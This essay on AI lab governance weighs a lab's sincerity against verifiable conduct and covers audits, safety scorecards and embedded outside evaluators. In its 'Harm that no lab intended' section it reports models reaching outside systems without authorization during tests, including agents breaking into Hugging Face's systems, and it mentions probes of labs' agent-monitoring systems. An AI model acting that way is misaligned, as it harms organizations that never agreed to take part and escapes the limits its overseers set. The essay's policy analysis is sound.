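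Joe Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's leaders and staff have good intentions but still considers the company dangerous. In late 2025 he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he estimates a double-digit percentage chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He sees a "serious chance" that Anthropic itself will cause, or play an important part in causing, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. He thinks everyone who works there should face this directly, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

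His reasons have little to do with insincerity. Anthropic faces the same competition as other labs, and he thinks nobody has an adequate plan for controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem first. But those systems might be faulty or even work against their makers, and people would find it increasingly hard to check the systems' work.

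Carlsmith took the job because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and because he expected to do useful work there. Labs are well placed, for example, to study alarming behavior in their own models and tell the public about it. But he is wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing such things when they would badly hurt its business. He thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the AI race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Others can dispute his estimate of the danger, but he had little reason to exaggerate it when describing his next employer.

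Bias is harder to admit than ignorance because biased people usually can't see it. In the comments on Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company said the shares hardly affected his decisions. He couldn't remember ever thinking about them when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders should find this risk plausible, but thought friends and colleagues distort a person's views far more than money does.

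The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997), quotes Pascal's remark that even the fairest man is not allowed to judge his own case. Pascal added that some people are so afraid of favoring themselves that they go to the opposite extreme. A sincere lab might make either mistake when it evaluates its own model, which is a reason to have someone else evaluate it too.

### Harm that no lab intended

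In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had reached outside systems without authorization during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic attributed its incidents to misconfigured tests. The affected organizations had not agreed to take part in the tests. Labs test hacking ability partly to learn how dangerous a model is, so in some of these cases a safety precaution led to the harm.

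The incidents are weak evidence about motive. Even a self-interested lab has reason to avoid breaking into strangers' computers. It might spend less on isolating its tests, though, which would make an accident somewhat more likely. Suppose a sincere lab had a 30 percent chance of such an incident during the year and a self-interested lab had a 40 percent chance. An outsider who initially saw a 50 percent chance that a lab was sincere should lower that to about 43 percent after learning that it had an incident.

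A simple count of incidents could mislead an outsider, because a lab that runs many tests and searches its records carefully will find more intrusions than a lab that does neither. It is also hard to tell whether the disclosures show candor. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep its part secret for long.

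The incidents are better evidence about risk. Four companies with different owners and different reputations for caution all failed to keep models within the limits of a test. The incidents don't show that the four are equally careful, because outsiders don't know how many tests each lab ran or how many intrusions it missed. But it would have been wrong to assume that a lab's models would stay contained because its leaders cared about safety.

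### Comparing a trusted lab with an audited one

Outside constraint can do more for safety than good motives. Suppose a lab finds itself 100 times with a model that would do serious harm if released. A sincere lab holds back every model it knows to be this dangerous, but it underestimates the danger half the time, so it releases 50. A self-interested lab tries to release all 100, and auditors block a share *q* of them. It therefore releases 100(1 - *q*), which is fewer than 50 if *q* is greater than one half.

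| Share that auditors block | Self-interested lab, audited | Sincere lab, not audited | Sincere lab, audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 30% | 70 | 50 | 35 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 50 | 5 |

If the unaudited sincere lab underestimates the danger half the time, the audited self-interested lab is safer once auditors block more than half of its dangerous releases. That threshold rises as the sincere lab's judgment improves. If the sincere lab underestimated the danger only 10 percent of the time, auditors would have to block more than 90 percent of the self-interested lab's dangerous releases.

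The last column shows that the sincere lab is still safer when both labs face the same auditors, so the example doesn't support preferring self-interested labs. It does show why a regulator shouldn't exempt a lab from audits just because its leaders seem trustworthy. In the example, better audits also make motive less important. Without audits, the sincere lab makes 50 fewer dangerous releases than the self-interested one, but when auditors block 90 percent of dangerous releases, the difference is only 5.

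These figures are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions. One, used in the last column, is that auditors are as likely to catch the sincere lab's mistakes as any other dangerous release. But auditors may notice the same obvious dangers as the lab and miss the same subtle ones. If they block exactly the 50 models that a sincere lab would have held back, both labs release the other 50, and the sincere lab's motives make no difference.

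The example makes other assumptions that favor the self-interested lab. It gives both labs the same number of dangerous models, but a lab that doesn't care about danger may build more of them. If it built 200, auditors would have to block more than 75 percent to bring its releases below 50. The lab may also mislead the auditors. Suppose they would block 60 percent of dangerous releases if they saw all the evidence, but only 40 percent if the lab hid its worst results. By hiding them, the lab would release 60 of its 100 dangerous models, more than the sincere lab releases without an audit.

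The example also treats all dangerous releases as equally harmful and leaves out the downside of blocking safe models by mistake. It covers only releases, but the incidents of 2026 happened during tests, so an audit just before release would have come too late to prevent them.

### How insincere promises can still bind

A self-interested lab may also be constrained by its own claims to be sincere. Elster called this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". In *Alchemies of the Mind*, he argues that people who misrepresent their motives end up acting differently than they otherwise would, because they can't use just any justification for what they do.

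He describes two constraints. Under the consistency constraint, a person who has appealed to a principle when it suited her finds it hard to abandon that principle when it doesn't. Under the imperfection constraint, she avoids principles that match her interests too perfectly, because people would recognize them as self-serving.

Suppose the head of a lab wants to slow down a competitor, so he argues publicly that no company should release a powerful model until outside testers have examined it. A rule that applied only to the competitor would have made his purpose obvious, so he chose one that also restricts his own lab. A year later his own model is ready and he wants to skip the testing, but he can't do so without looking like a hypocrite. Altman may be in a similar position because he promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. Whatever his reason for promising, OpenAI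 must now let the evaluators in or explain why it hasn't.

People can also come to believe what they only pretended to believe. Elster cites economists who studied wage negotiations and suggested that negotiators may choose comparisons because they help their side, then forget why they chose them and come to regard them as fair. A lab leader who started talking about safety to attract recruits might likewise come to believe what he says, but he might equally come to believe his own excuses for moving fast.

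The need to give principled reasons constrains a lab only weakly when it has many respectable principles to choose from. Elster estimates that wage bargainers can appeal to well over a hundred plausible-sounding norms, and says a group would have to be unlucky or inept not to find one that justified a larger share. A lab that wants to release a model quickly can say that society needs time to adapt to it, that real use reveals flaws that tests miss, or that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones. Any of these may be true, but a lab that can switch between them without seeming inconsistent can justify nearly anything.

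A lab can also escape the charge of hypocrisy by promising less. Jeffers and Schaefer, in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, point out that people condemn a mismatch between words and actions even when they would have accepted either alone, and that good actions don't make up for bad words, or vice versa. A lab that breaks a safety promise therefore can't easily restore its reputation by pointing to its other good work. But it can remove the mismatch by withdrawing the promise, without making anyone safer. By dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Anthropic made it harder for critics to call it a hypocrite if it later failed to pause. A lab that never made such a pledge avoids this pressure, even if its conduct is worse.

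Hypocrisy can do good only when it has an audience. *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2000) compares the convention that wrote the US Constitution with the French assembly of 1789. The Americans met in secret, and some bargained frankly for their states' interests. The French debated in front of spectators and always appealed to the public good.

But publicity also had costs. The Americans found it easier to change their minds, while the French became stubborn and competed to sound the most principled. Many French delegates also voted against their convictions because they feared the crowds in Paris. Public promises might likewise keep a lab testing its models when it would rather stop, but they might also make it keep using a test that its researchers know is useless. These promises would have much less influence on decisions that outsiders never hear about.

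### Whether a bad motive makes an act wrong

Even someone who accepts all this about risk may feel that a lab does wrong if it acts from greed but not if it acts from concern. Philosophers have long argued about this, mostly in debates over the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that a person may sometimes cause a bad effect, even innocent deaths, as an unavoidable and proportionate side effect of pursuing something good. But she may not intend that effect, either for its own sake or as a means.

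McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, discusses the standard example of two bombers fighting in a just war. Both bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children so that the enemy will surrender. Their movements and the results are the same, but the doctrine of double effect permits only the tactical bomber to drop his bombs.

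Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks it is absurd to make an act's permissibility depend on the intention behind it. If a pilot asks whether he may drop his bombs, it would be strange to tell him to examine his intentions. She argues that people confuse whether an act is permissible with whether it shows that the person who does it is bad. Suppose a dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him, and his doctor is glad to give it because she dislikes him. Her motive is a serious moral fault, but if giving the drug is permissible, the patient shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better motives.

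In his part of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon explains why it is tempting to confuse whether an act is wrong with whether the person decided well. People use moral principles both to decide what to do and to judge afterward how someone decided. Suppose a person breaks a promise for money. We can criticize him for treating the money as a good enough reason, but his act was wrong because he had promised, and it would have been wrong whatever he hoped to gain. Scanlon develops the argument in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Lillehammer's *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010) explains that the book separates a deliberative question, whether an act is permissible, from a critical one, whether the agent gave the right weight to the right reasons.

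On this view, a lab that has promised to pause and has no excuse for breaking the promise acts wrongly by continuing, whether its leaders want money or sincerely hope to stay ahead of a more dangerous competitor. Their motives affect what outsiders should think of them as people. A more dangerous competitor might give the lab an excuse, but whether one exists does not depend on the leaders' motives.

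McMahan thinks double effect is probably now a minority view among moral philosophers, but he doesn't think Thomson's objection defeats it. The terror bomber already has a reason for dropping his bombs, and he may want to know whether he is allowed to act on it. Defenders of the doctrine can tell him that he isn't, without asking anyone to examine their own intentions. The philosopher Warren Quinn adds that people's rights protect them more strongly against harm that others intend than against harm they merely foresee.

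Frances Kamm replies that the bomber's victims have no right that he act for a good reason, since his reason makes no difference to what happens to them. McMahan answers that this objection would also count against a distinction most of Kamm's allies accept. They believe that killing someone is worse than letting him die, even when he would otherwise die at the same moment. That distinction also concerns what the agent does, and may make no difference to the victim. *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect* (Cavanaugh 2016) likewise defends Elizabeth Anscombe's view that the difference between intending and foreseeing a harm is crucial to judging the act as well as the agent.

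Much of the dispute over whether intentions affect permissibility makes no difference to how one should judge AI labs. Hardly any lab wants a catastrophe or needs one to achieve its goals. If a self-interested lab releases a dangerous model for the revenue, the harm is a side effect, as it would be for a sincere lab. Under the doctrine of double effect, the test for both is therefore whether the good they do is in proportion to the danger. McMahan notes that few people have thought a good intention could make an otherwise impermissible act permissible. Both sides can therefore agree that a sincere lab has no right to impose an excessive risk.

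Carlsmith thinks AI systems far more capable than people are currently too risky to build for their medical and economic benefits alone. In his view, the only workable justification is that someone else will build them anyway. To assess that justification, outsiders have to estimate what other companies and governments would do if a lab stopped, and the sincerity of the lab's leaders doesn't help with that estimate.

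Scanlon accepts that intentions sometimes matter to whether an act is permissible, because they can help predict what a person will do next or because someone else is relying on them. Suppose you tell a friend your strategy for winning an election, and she lets you go on talking although she plans to run against you. She wrongs you by taking advantage of your false belief about her intentions. By the same reasoning, if lab leaders didn't care about safety but knew a recruit was joining because she thought they did, they would wrong her by letting her believe it, even if their models never hurt anyone.

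Lillehammer thinks Scanlon still gives intention too small a role. Suppose someone truthfully tells your friends that you failed in a talent contest, but only to humiliate you. Lillehammer argues that this purpose is part of the act, and that we need no deeper explanation of why the act is wrong. A lab that published a former employee's embarrassing mistakes just to humiliate her might be acting wrongly for the same reason, but this would not make its models more dangerous.

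## How conduct can be tested without asking about motive

A conduct-only test gives the same result whatever the lab's motive. Driving tests work this way. The examiner records whether the candidate stopped at the red light, and someone who stopped only because the examiner was watching still passes. An outsider can build a similar test for an AI lab in five steps.

The first step is to state a standard specific enough that a lab could fail it. Such a standard might require an outside team to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to finish at least 14 days before release. Hardly any lab could fail a promise to test its models "responsibly" before release, because nobody has said what counts as responsible.

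The outsider then names the evidence, here the testers' dated report and the release date. She also has to decide in advance whether missing evidence counts as failure. If it does, a lab that tests in secret will fail, but if it doesn't, a lab that never tests can avoid failing by staying silent.

The third step is to choose a checker, who needs enough access to see the evidence, enough skill to understand it and enough independence to report a bad result without losing the job. The fourth is to set a scoring rule. If the lab met the standard for four of its five releases, it might score 80 percent, unless one untested model is enough to fail under the rule.

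Finally, failing the test needs to have a consequence, such as a customer cancelling a contract, a funder withholding the next payment, or a regulator imposing a fine. Without one, the test still informs people, but a lab that cares only about money has little reason to pass it.

A checker doesn't have to know why the lab arranged the tests, unless the wording of the standard makes motive relevant. If the lab must act "in good faith" or take a danger "seriously", the checker has to judge what the lab's leaders were thinking.

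The idea became prominent in AI policy with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of coauthors. They argued that developers should make claims that others can verify, and proposed ways to do so, including outside audits, payments to people who find safety flaws, a shared record of AI incidents, and better measurement of the computing power that projects use. Few labs had made safety promises specific enough for anyone to check in 2020, but in 2023 the US government collected a set of them.

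### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept these commitments. It divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' own wording.

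| Commitment | Indicators | One thing that could earn a point |
|---|---|---|
| Attack one's own models to find dangers | 3 | Having outsiders do this too |
| Share information about risks | 4 | Joining a forum for the purpose |
| Protect model weights | 3 | A program to detect insider threats |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | A bounty program that covers AI systems |
| Label AI-made audio and images | 4 | A robust watermark |
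| Report publicly on models | 7 | Publishing safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 4 | Empowering trust and safety teams |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | Supporting training for students and workers |

A company earned a point if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. It earned no point if the researchers found no such document or thought the evidence was insufficient. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores each, and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

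The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, one indicator ahead of Anthropic with 80, followed by Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41.

The companies did worst on the commitment to protect their model weights, as judged by what they had shown publicly. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero and none earned full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. Only the lower figure is possible, because the five companies that scored anything could have earned at most 10 of the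 48 available points, or 21 percent. The companies did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34 percent and eight companies scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies could disclose more without harming their security, since at least one company met each of the indicators on weights.

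Earning a point doesn't prove much either. The companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams and to protect children, without saying how. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also undermined those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI finished first after a year in which many of its best-known safety researchers left. It missed the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, but that was only one of thirty points.

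The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but might have done so without a promise to the White House, since such reports help advertise the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, and apply only to companies whose business they suit. They also suggest that, perhaps six months after signing, companies report what they have done and make clear what they changed.

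### Where the AI Safety Index judges attitudes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, takes a broader approach. In July 2026 it published the fourth edition of its scorecard for AI companies, the *AI Safety Index*. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains such as risk assessment and governance. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they used news reports and outside research as well as company documents. They also sent the companies a survey, which five answered.

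Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the domains. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

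Both scorecards put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta, but they measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their promises, while the index grades whether their conduct is good enough. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development under certain conditions, and the index's reviewers could penalize them for it. A test that covered only current promises would miss the pledges they had dropped. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described these changes as voluntary safety rules eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

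The broader approach gives reviewers more room to grade attitudes. Some of the indicators cover acts that anyone could check, but for others, reviewers must assess what a company's leaders believe or how its staff feel.

| Indicator | What it covers | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | Whether the company pays people who find safety flaws | Conduct |
| System prompt transparency | Whether it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models | Conduct |
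| Policy engagement | What it says and does about proposed safety laws | Conduct, but reviewers must decide which positions are good |
| Superintelligence statement | Whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree it is safe | A public act that expresses an opinion |
| Extreme-risk transparency | Whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks | Attitude, as expressed in speech |
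| Reporting culture | Whether employees feel they can safely raise concerns | Attitude, inferred partly from past incidents |

Suppose two labs test, secure and release their models in exactly the same way. The head of one often warns that AI could destroy humanity, and the head of the other calls such talk science fiction. The first lab would probably get a better grade for existential safety or information sharing. The reviewers faulted Mistral, for example, because its leaders downplay the risks of advanced AI. Speeches are conduct too, and they can influence governments. But they are easy to make, so outsiders may learn less from a grade that rewards them than from one based on tests and safeguards.

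A yes-or-no rubric still requires some judgment, and the two researchers disagreed on a quarter of their initial scores. But they had to justify each score with a quotation, which others can dispute. A reviewer's overall impression of a domain is harder to dispute, particularly since the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

The Future of Life Institute could drop every indicator that involves attitudes, but it would lose information. It worries that its focus on documented practices already undervalues safety culture, which is hard to measure. Reviewers could turn some of these indicators into tests of conduct. For example, they could count how many safety concerns employees raised in a year, how many led to changes, and how many of the employees who raised them still worked there a year later. No company publishes all of these figures, so someone would have to collect them inside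 the companies.

### Letting outsiders in

Both scorecards rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. The institute says it can't independently verify the companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. An auditor with access to internal records can check some of those claims directly.

After leaving OpenAI, Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his coauthors proposed four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The first resembles the outside testing that labs already commission, in which testers have limited time and access. The fourth would have to be reliable enough for rival governments to base a treaty on it, even if a company was trying to deceive its auditors. With such a scale, an outsider who hears that a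 lab passed an audit can ask how hard it would have been to cheat.

The timing of an audit also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. Some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Others depend on the company's monitoring and on how its staff respond to warnings, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone.

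The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 are meant to solve this problem by working inside the labs. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should be able to follow a model through training, talk to employees and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. It added that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

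Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction hides.

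Anthropic gives independent evaluators different terms. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. Outsiders who hear that independent evaluators work with Anthropic therefore need to know which tier each one is in.

OpenAI began with a short trial. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher between July 21 and August 11. The researchers examined internal code and documents, spoke to some technical staff, and found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose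 what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on differing terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo is allowed to publicly describe the limits of its work.

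Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff would have six weeks, starting in early December, to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. It can also request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

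Some of the terms make it harder for OpenAI to use these powers unnoticed. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so outsiders can learn that OpenAI withheld a document even though they may never learn what was in it. Transluce will also say how the refusals affected its conclusions. It isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, and its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

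### What the labs had delivered by December

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", which is specific enough to test. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

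OpenAI replied that no standards existed for embedded evaluation, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program and praised the choice of evaluators, but concluded that the program didn't meet Altman's pledge. On the published terms he is right, and the result of the test would be the same whether OpenAI was protecting trade secrets, hiding problems or simply starting small.

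| Commitment | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will embed outside evaluators | METR has been working inside since October, and the other partnerships are more limited |
| OpenAI will match this, with employee-like access | OpenAI has signed agreements with four organizations, on narrower terms than it promised |
| Signatories of the White House Accord will use independent auditors or evaluators | The White House has set a deadline of December 31 |
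| Illinois will require annual audits | The requirement starts in 2028 |

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit reported in September 2026 that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. OpenAI presents its new program as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The program can satisfy the accord and still fall short of Altman's promise, which went further.

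The accord has no mechanism for checking whether companies carry it out, which was the main weakness that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given developers until the end of December to hire external safety auditors. In January anyone will be able to check which companies have done so, though hiring an auditor is much easier than passing a rigorous audit.

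Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require audits every year from 2028. Companies won't be able to drop a legal requirement when it becomes inconvenient, as labs have done with their own pledges. But labs may release several generations of models before the first audit is due.

In early December, Congress was considering three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. The other two would rely on independent organizations. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

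### Compliance on paper

A lab can pass a test without becoming safer. In the White House study, companies that made no audio or image models automatically met the four indicators on labeling such content. Those indicators were worth 13 percent of the total score, more than the 10 percent for everything a company did to protect its model weights from theft.

The AI Safety Index can mislead because each domain counts equally toward the overall grade. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers its preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Sharing information about a danger helps other people respond to it, but it can't make up for failing to control the model.

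It is hard to tell whether labs with better scores are safer. The four companies that disclosed unauthorized intrusions by their models in 2026 also received the four highest grades in the index. They may have looked harder for such incidents, or the grades may be a poor measure of how well a company contains its models. Nobody can check the scores against catastrophes that haven't happened, and some important decisions will never come up in any test.

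Promises are easier to compare with results in the chemical industry, because American factories have to report how much toxic waste they release. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main American trade association later created a program called Responsible Care and required its members to join and follow its codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But members assessed their own compliance, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

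Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government pollution data from 1987 to 1996, covering about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. This let them see whether members polluted less than expected and whether they improved faster than nonmembers.

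King and Lenox found that companies polluting more than their peers were more likely to belong to the program, and that members improved more slowly than nonmembers. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result in 2013 using data through 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the program.

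Membership in Responsible Care may have given polluters a better reputation without making them change. If so, a customer who preferred members would have done worse than one who ignored the program. An AI lab could likewise gain public confidence by signing an accord and then feel less pressure to improve. The comparison has limits, since chemical companies already knew how to measure the pollution they were trying to control, while labs and their critics still disagree about how to measure a model's danger.

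King and Lenox blamed the program's failure on its lack of explicit sanctions, which let companies enjoy the benefits of membership without doing the work. They didn't conclude that voluntary programs always fail. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programs and found that they didn't tend to attract heavier polluters where the association was prepared to expel members that broke the rules. The chemical association later began to require certification by outside auditors.

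Outside auditors help only if they have reason to report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

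AI labs still use something closer to the old system. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that embarrasses one lab may worry that others won't invite it. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic and its partner Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for approving evaluators' staff and limiting whom they can talk to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support the article's description.

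A regulator could copy the Gujarat experiment by assigning evaluators to labs, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of the work. Repeating the work would be difficult. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Few people have the skills for such an investigation, and a second team would need many of the same people.

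## When knowing the motive improves prediction

An evaluator can check whether a lab ran the tests it promised, but nobody can write a test for every situation its staff will face. The best reason to care about a lab's motives is that they help outsiders predict what staff will do in the situations no test covers. Suppose a researcher notices one evening that a model is behaving oddly, in a way that no policy mentions. She can stop the run and investigate, or make a note and go home. Her choice depends partly on what she cares about and what she thinks her managers want.

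Suppose tests cover 70 percent of a lab's safety-relevant decisions. A sincere lab and a self-interested lab both make 95 percent of those decisions carefully, because both want to pass. In the other 30 percent, the sincere lab acts carefully 80 percent of the time and the self-interested lab 30 percent. Out of 1,000 decisions, they would make this many carefully:

| | Sincere lab | Self-interested lab |
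|---|---|---|
| Tested decisions (700) | 665 | 665 |
| Untested decisions (300) | 240 | 90 |
| All decisions (1,000) | 905 | 755 |

The labs differ by 15 percentage points overall, but their test results are identical. An outsider who looked only at those results would think the two labs equally safe.

Knowing for certain which lab was sincere would therefore be valuable, but outsiders usually have only weak evidence. If *p* is the probability that a lab is sincere, an outsider should expect the share of its untested decisions in which it acts carefully to be 0.3 + 0.5*p*. Evidence that raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.67 would raise that share from 55 to about 63 percent, but it would raise her forecast for all the lab's decisions by only 2.5 percentage points.

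If tests covered 90 percent of decisions, the self-interested lab would make 885 of the 1,000 carefully instead of 755, and the gap between the labs would shrink to 5 percentage points. A regulator who can order new tests should probably do that before investigating a lab's sincerity. A recruit can't order tests, so she has to predict how the lab will behave when it isn't being tested.

### Why more tests may not close the gap

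Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what each side must do in every possible situation. The economist Oliver Hart argued that what matters in the situations it doesn't cover is who has the right to decide. If a supply contract doesn't mention a new kind of engine, for example, the owner of the parts factory decides whether to make parts for it.

A safety framework leaves even more to one party's discretion. The lab writes it, interprets it and can rewrite it, and the recruits and funders who rely on it usually can't sue. The February edition of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), acknowledges that the company couldn't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had become dangerous, or which safeguards the model would then need, so someone at the company will have to decide.

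Adding tests to fill these gaps can make the untested work worse, as *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) explains. If a school pays a teacher according to her pupils' test scores, she has a reason to spend more time on what the test covers and less on everything else. When the untested work matters enough, the school may do better to pay her a fixed salary. But that works only if she will do some of the untested work without a reward, because she enjoys it or cares about her pupils.

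The same thing can happen at a lab with 100 safety staff, some preparing for outside tests and the rest looking for dangers that no test covers. Assume that either team must be four times as large to achieve twice as much. If the lab wants the most value from its staff, it will divide them in proportion to the square of the value it places on each kind of work.

Suppose outsiders at first give the lab a reward worth 1 for passing tests, and avoiding other problems is also worth 1 to its business. Outsiders then raise the reward for passing tests to 3. A sincere lab has the same incentives but also values each kind of work at 3 for its own sake.

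| Lab | Reward for passing tests | Staff on tested work | Staff on untested work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Weak | 50 | 50 |
| Self-interested | Strong | 90 | 10 |
| Sincere | Weak | 50 | 50 |
| Sincere | Strong | 69 | 31 |

The stronger reward draws people away from untested work at both labs, but the sincere lab keeps three times as many people on it. The self-interested lab will get better test results because it has more people on the tested work, so an outsider who compared the results would prefer the wrong lab.

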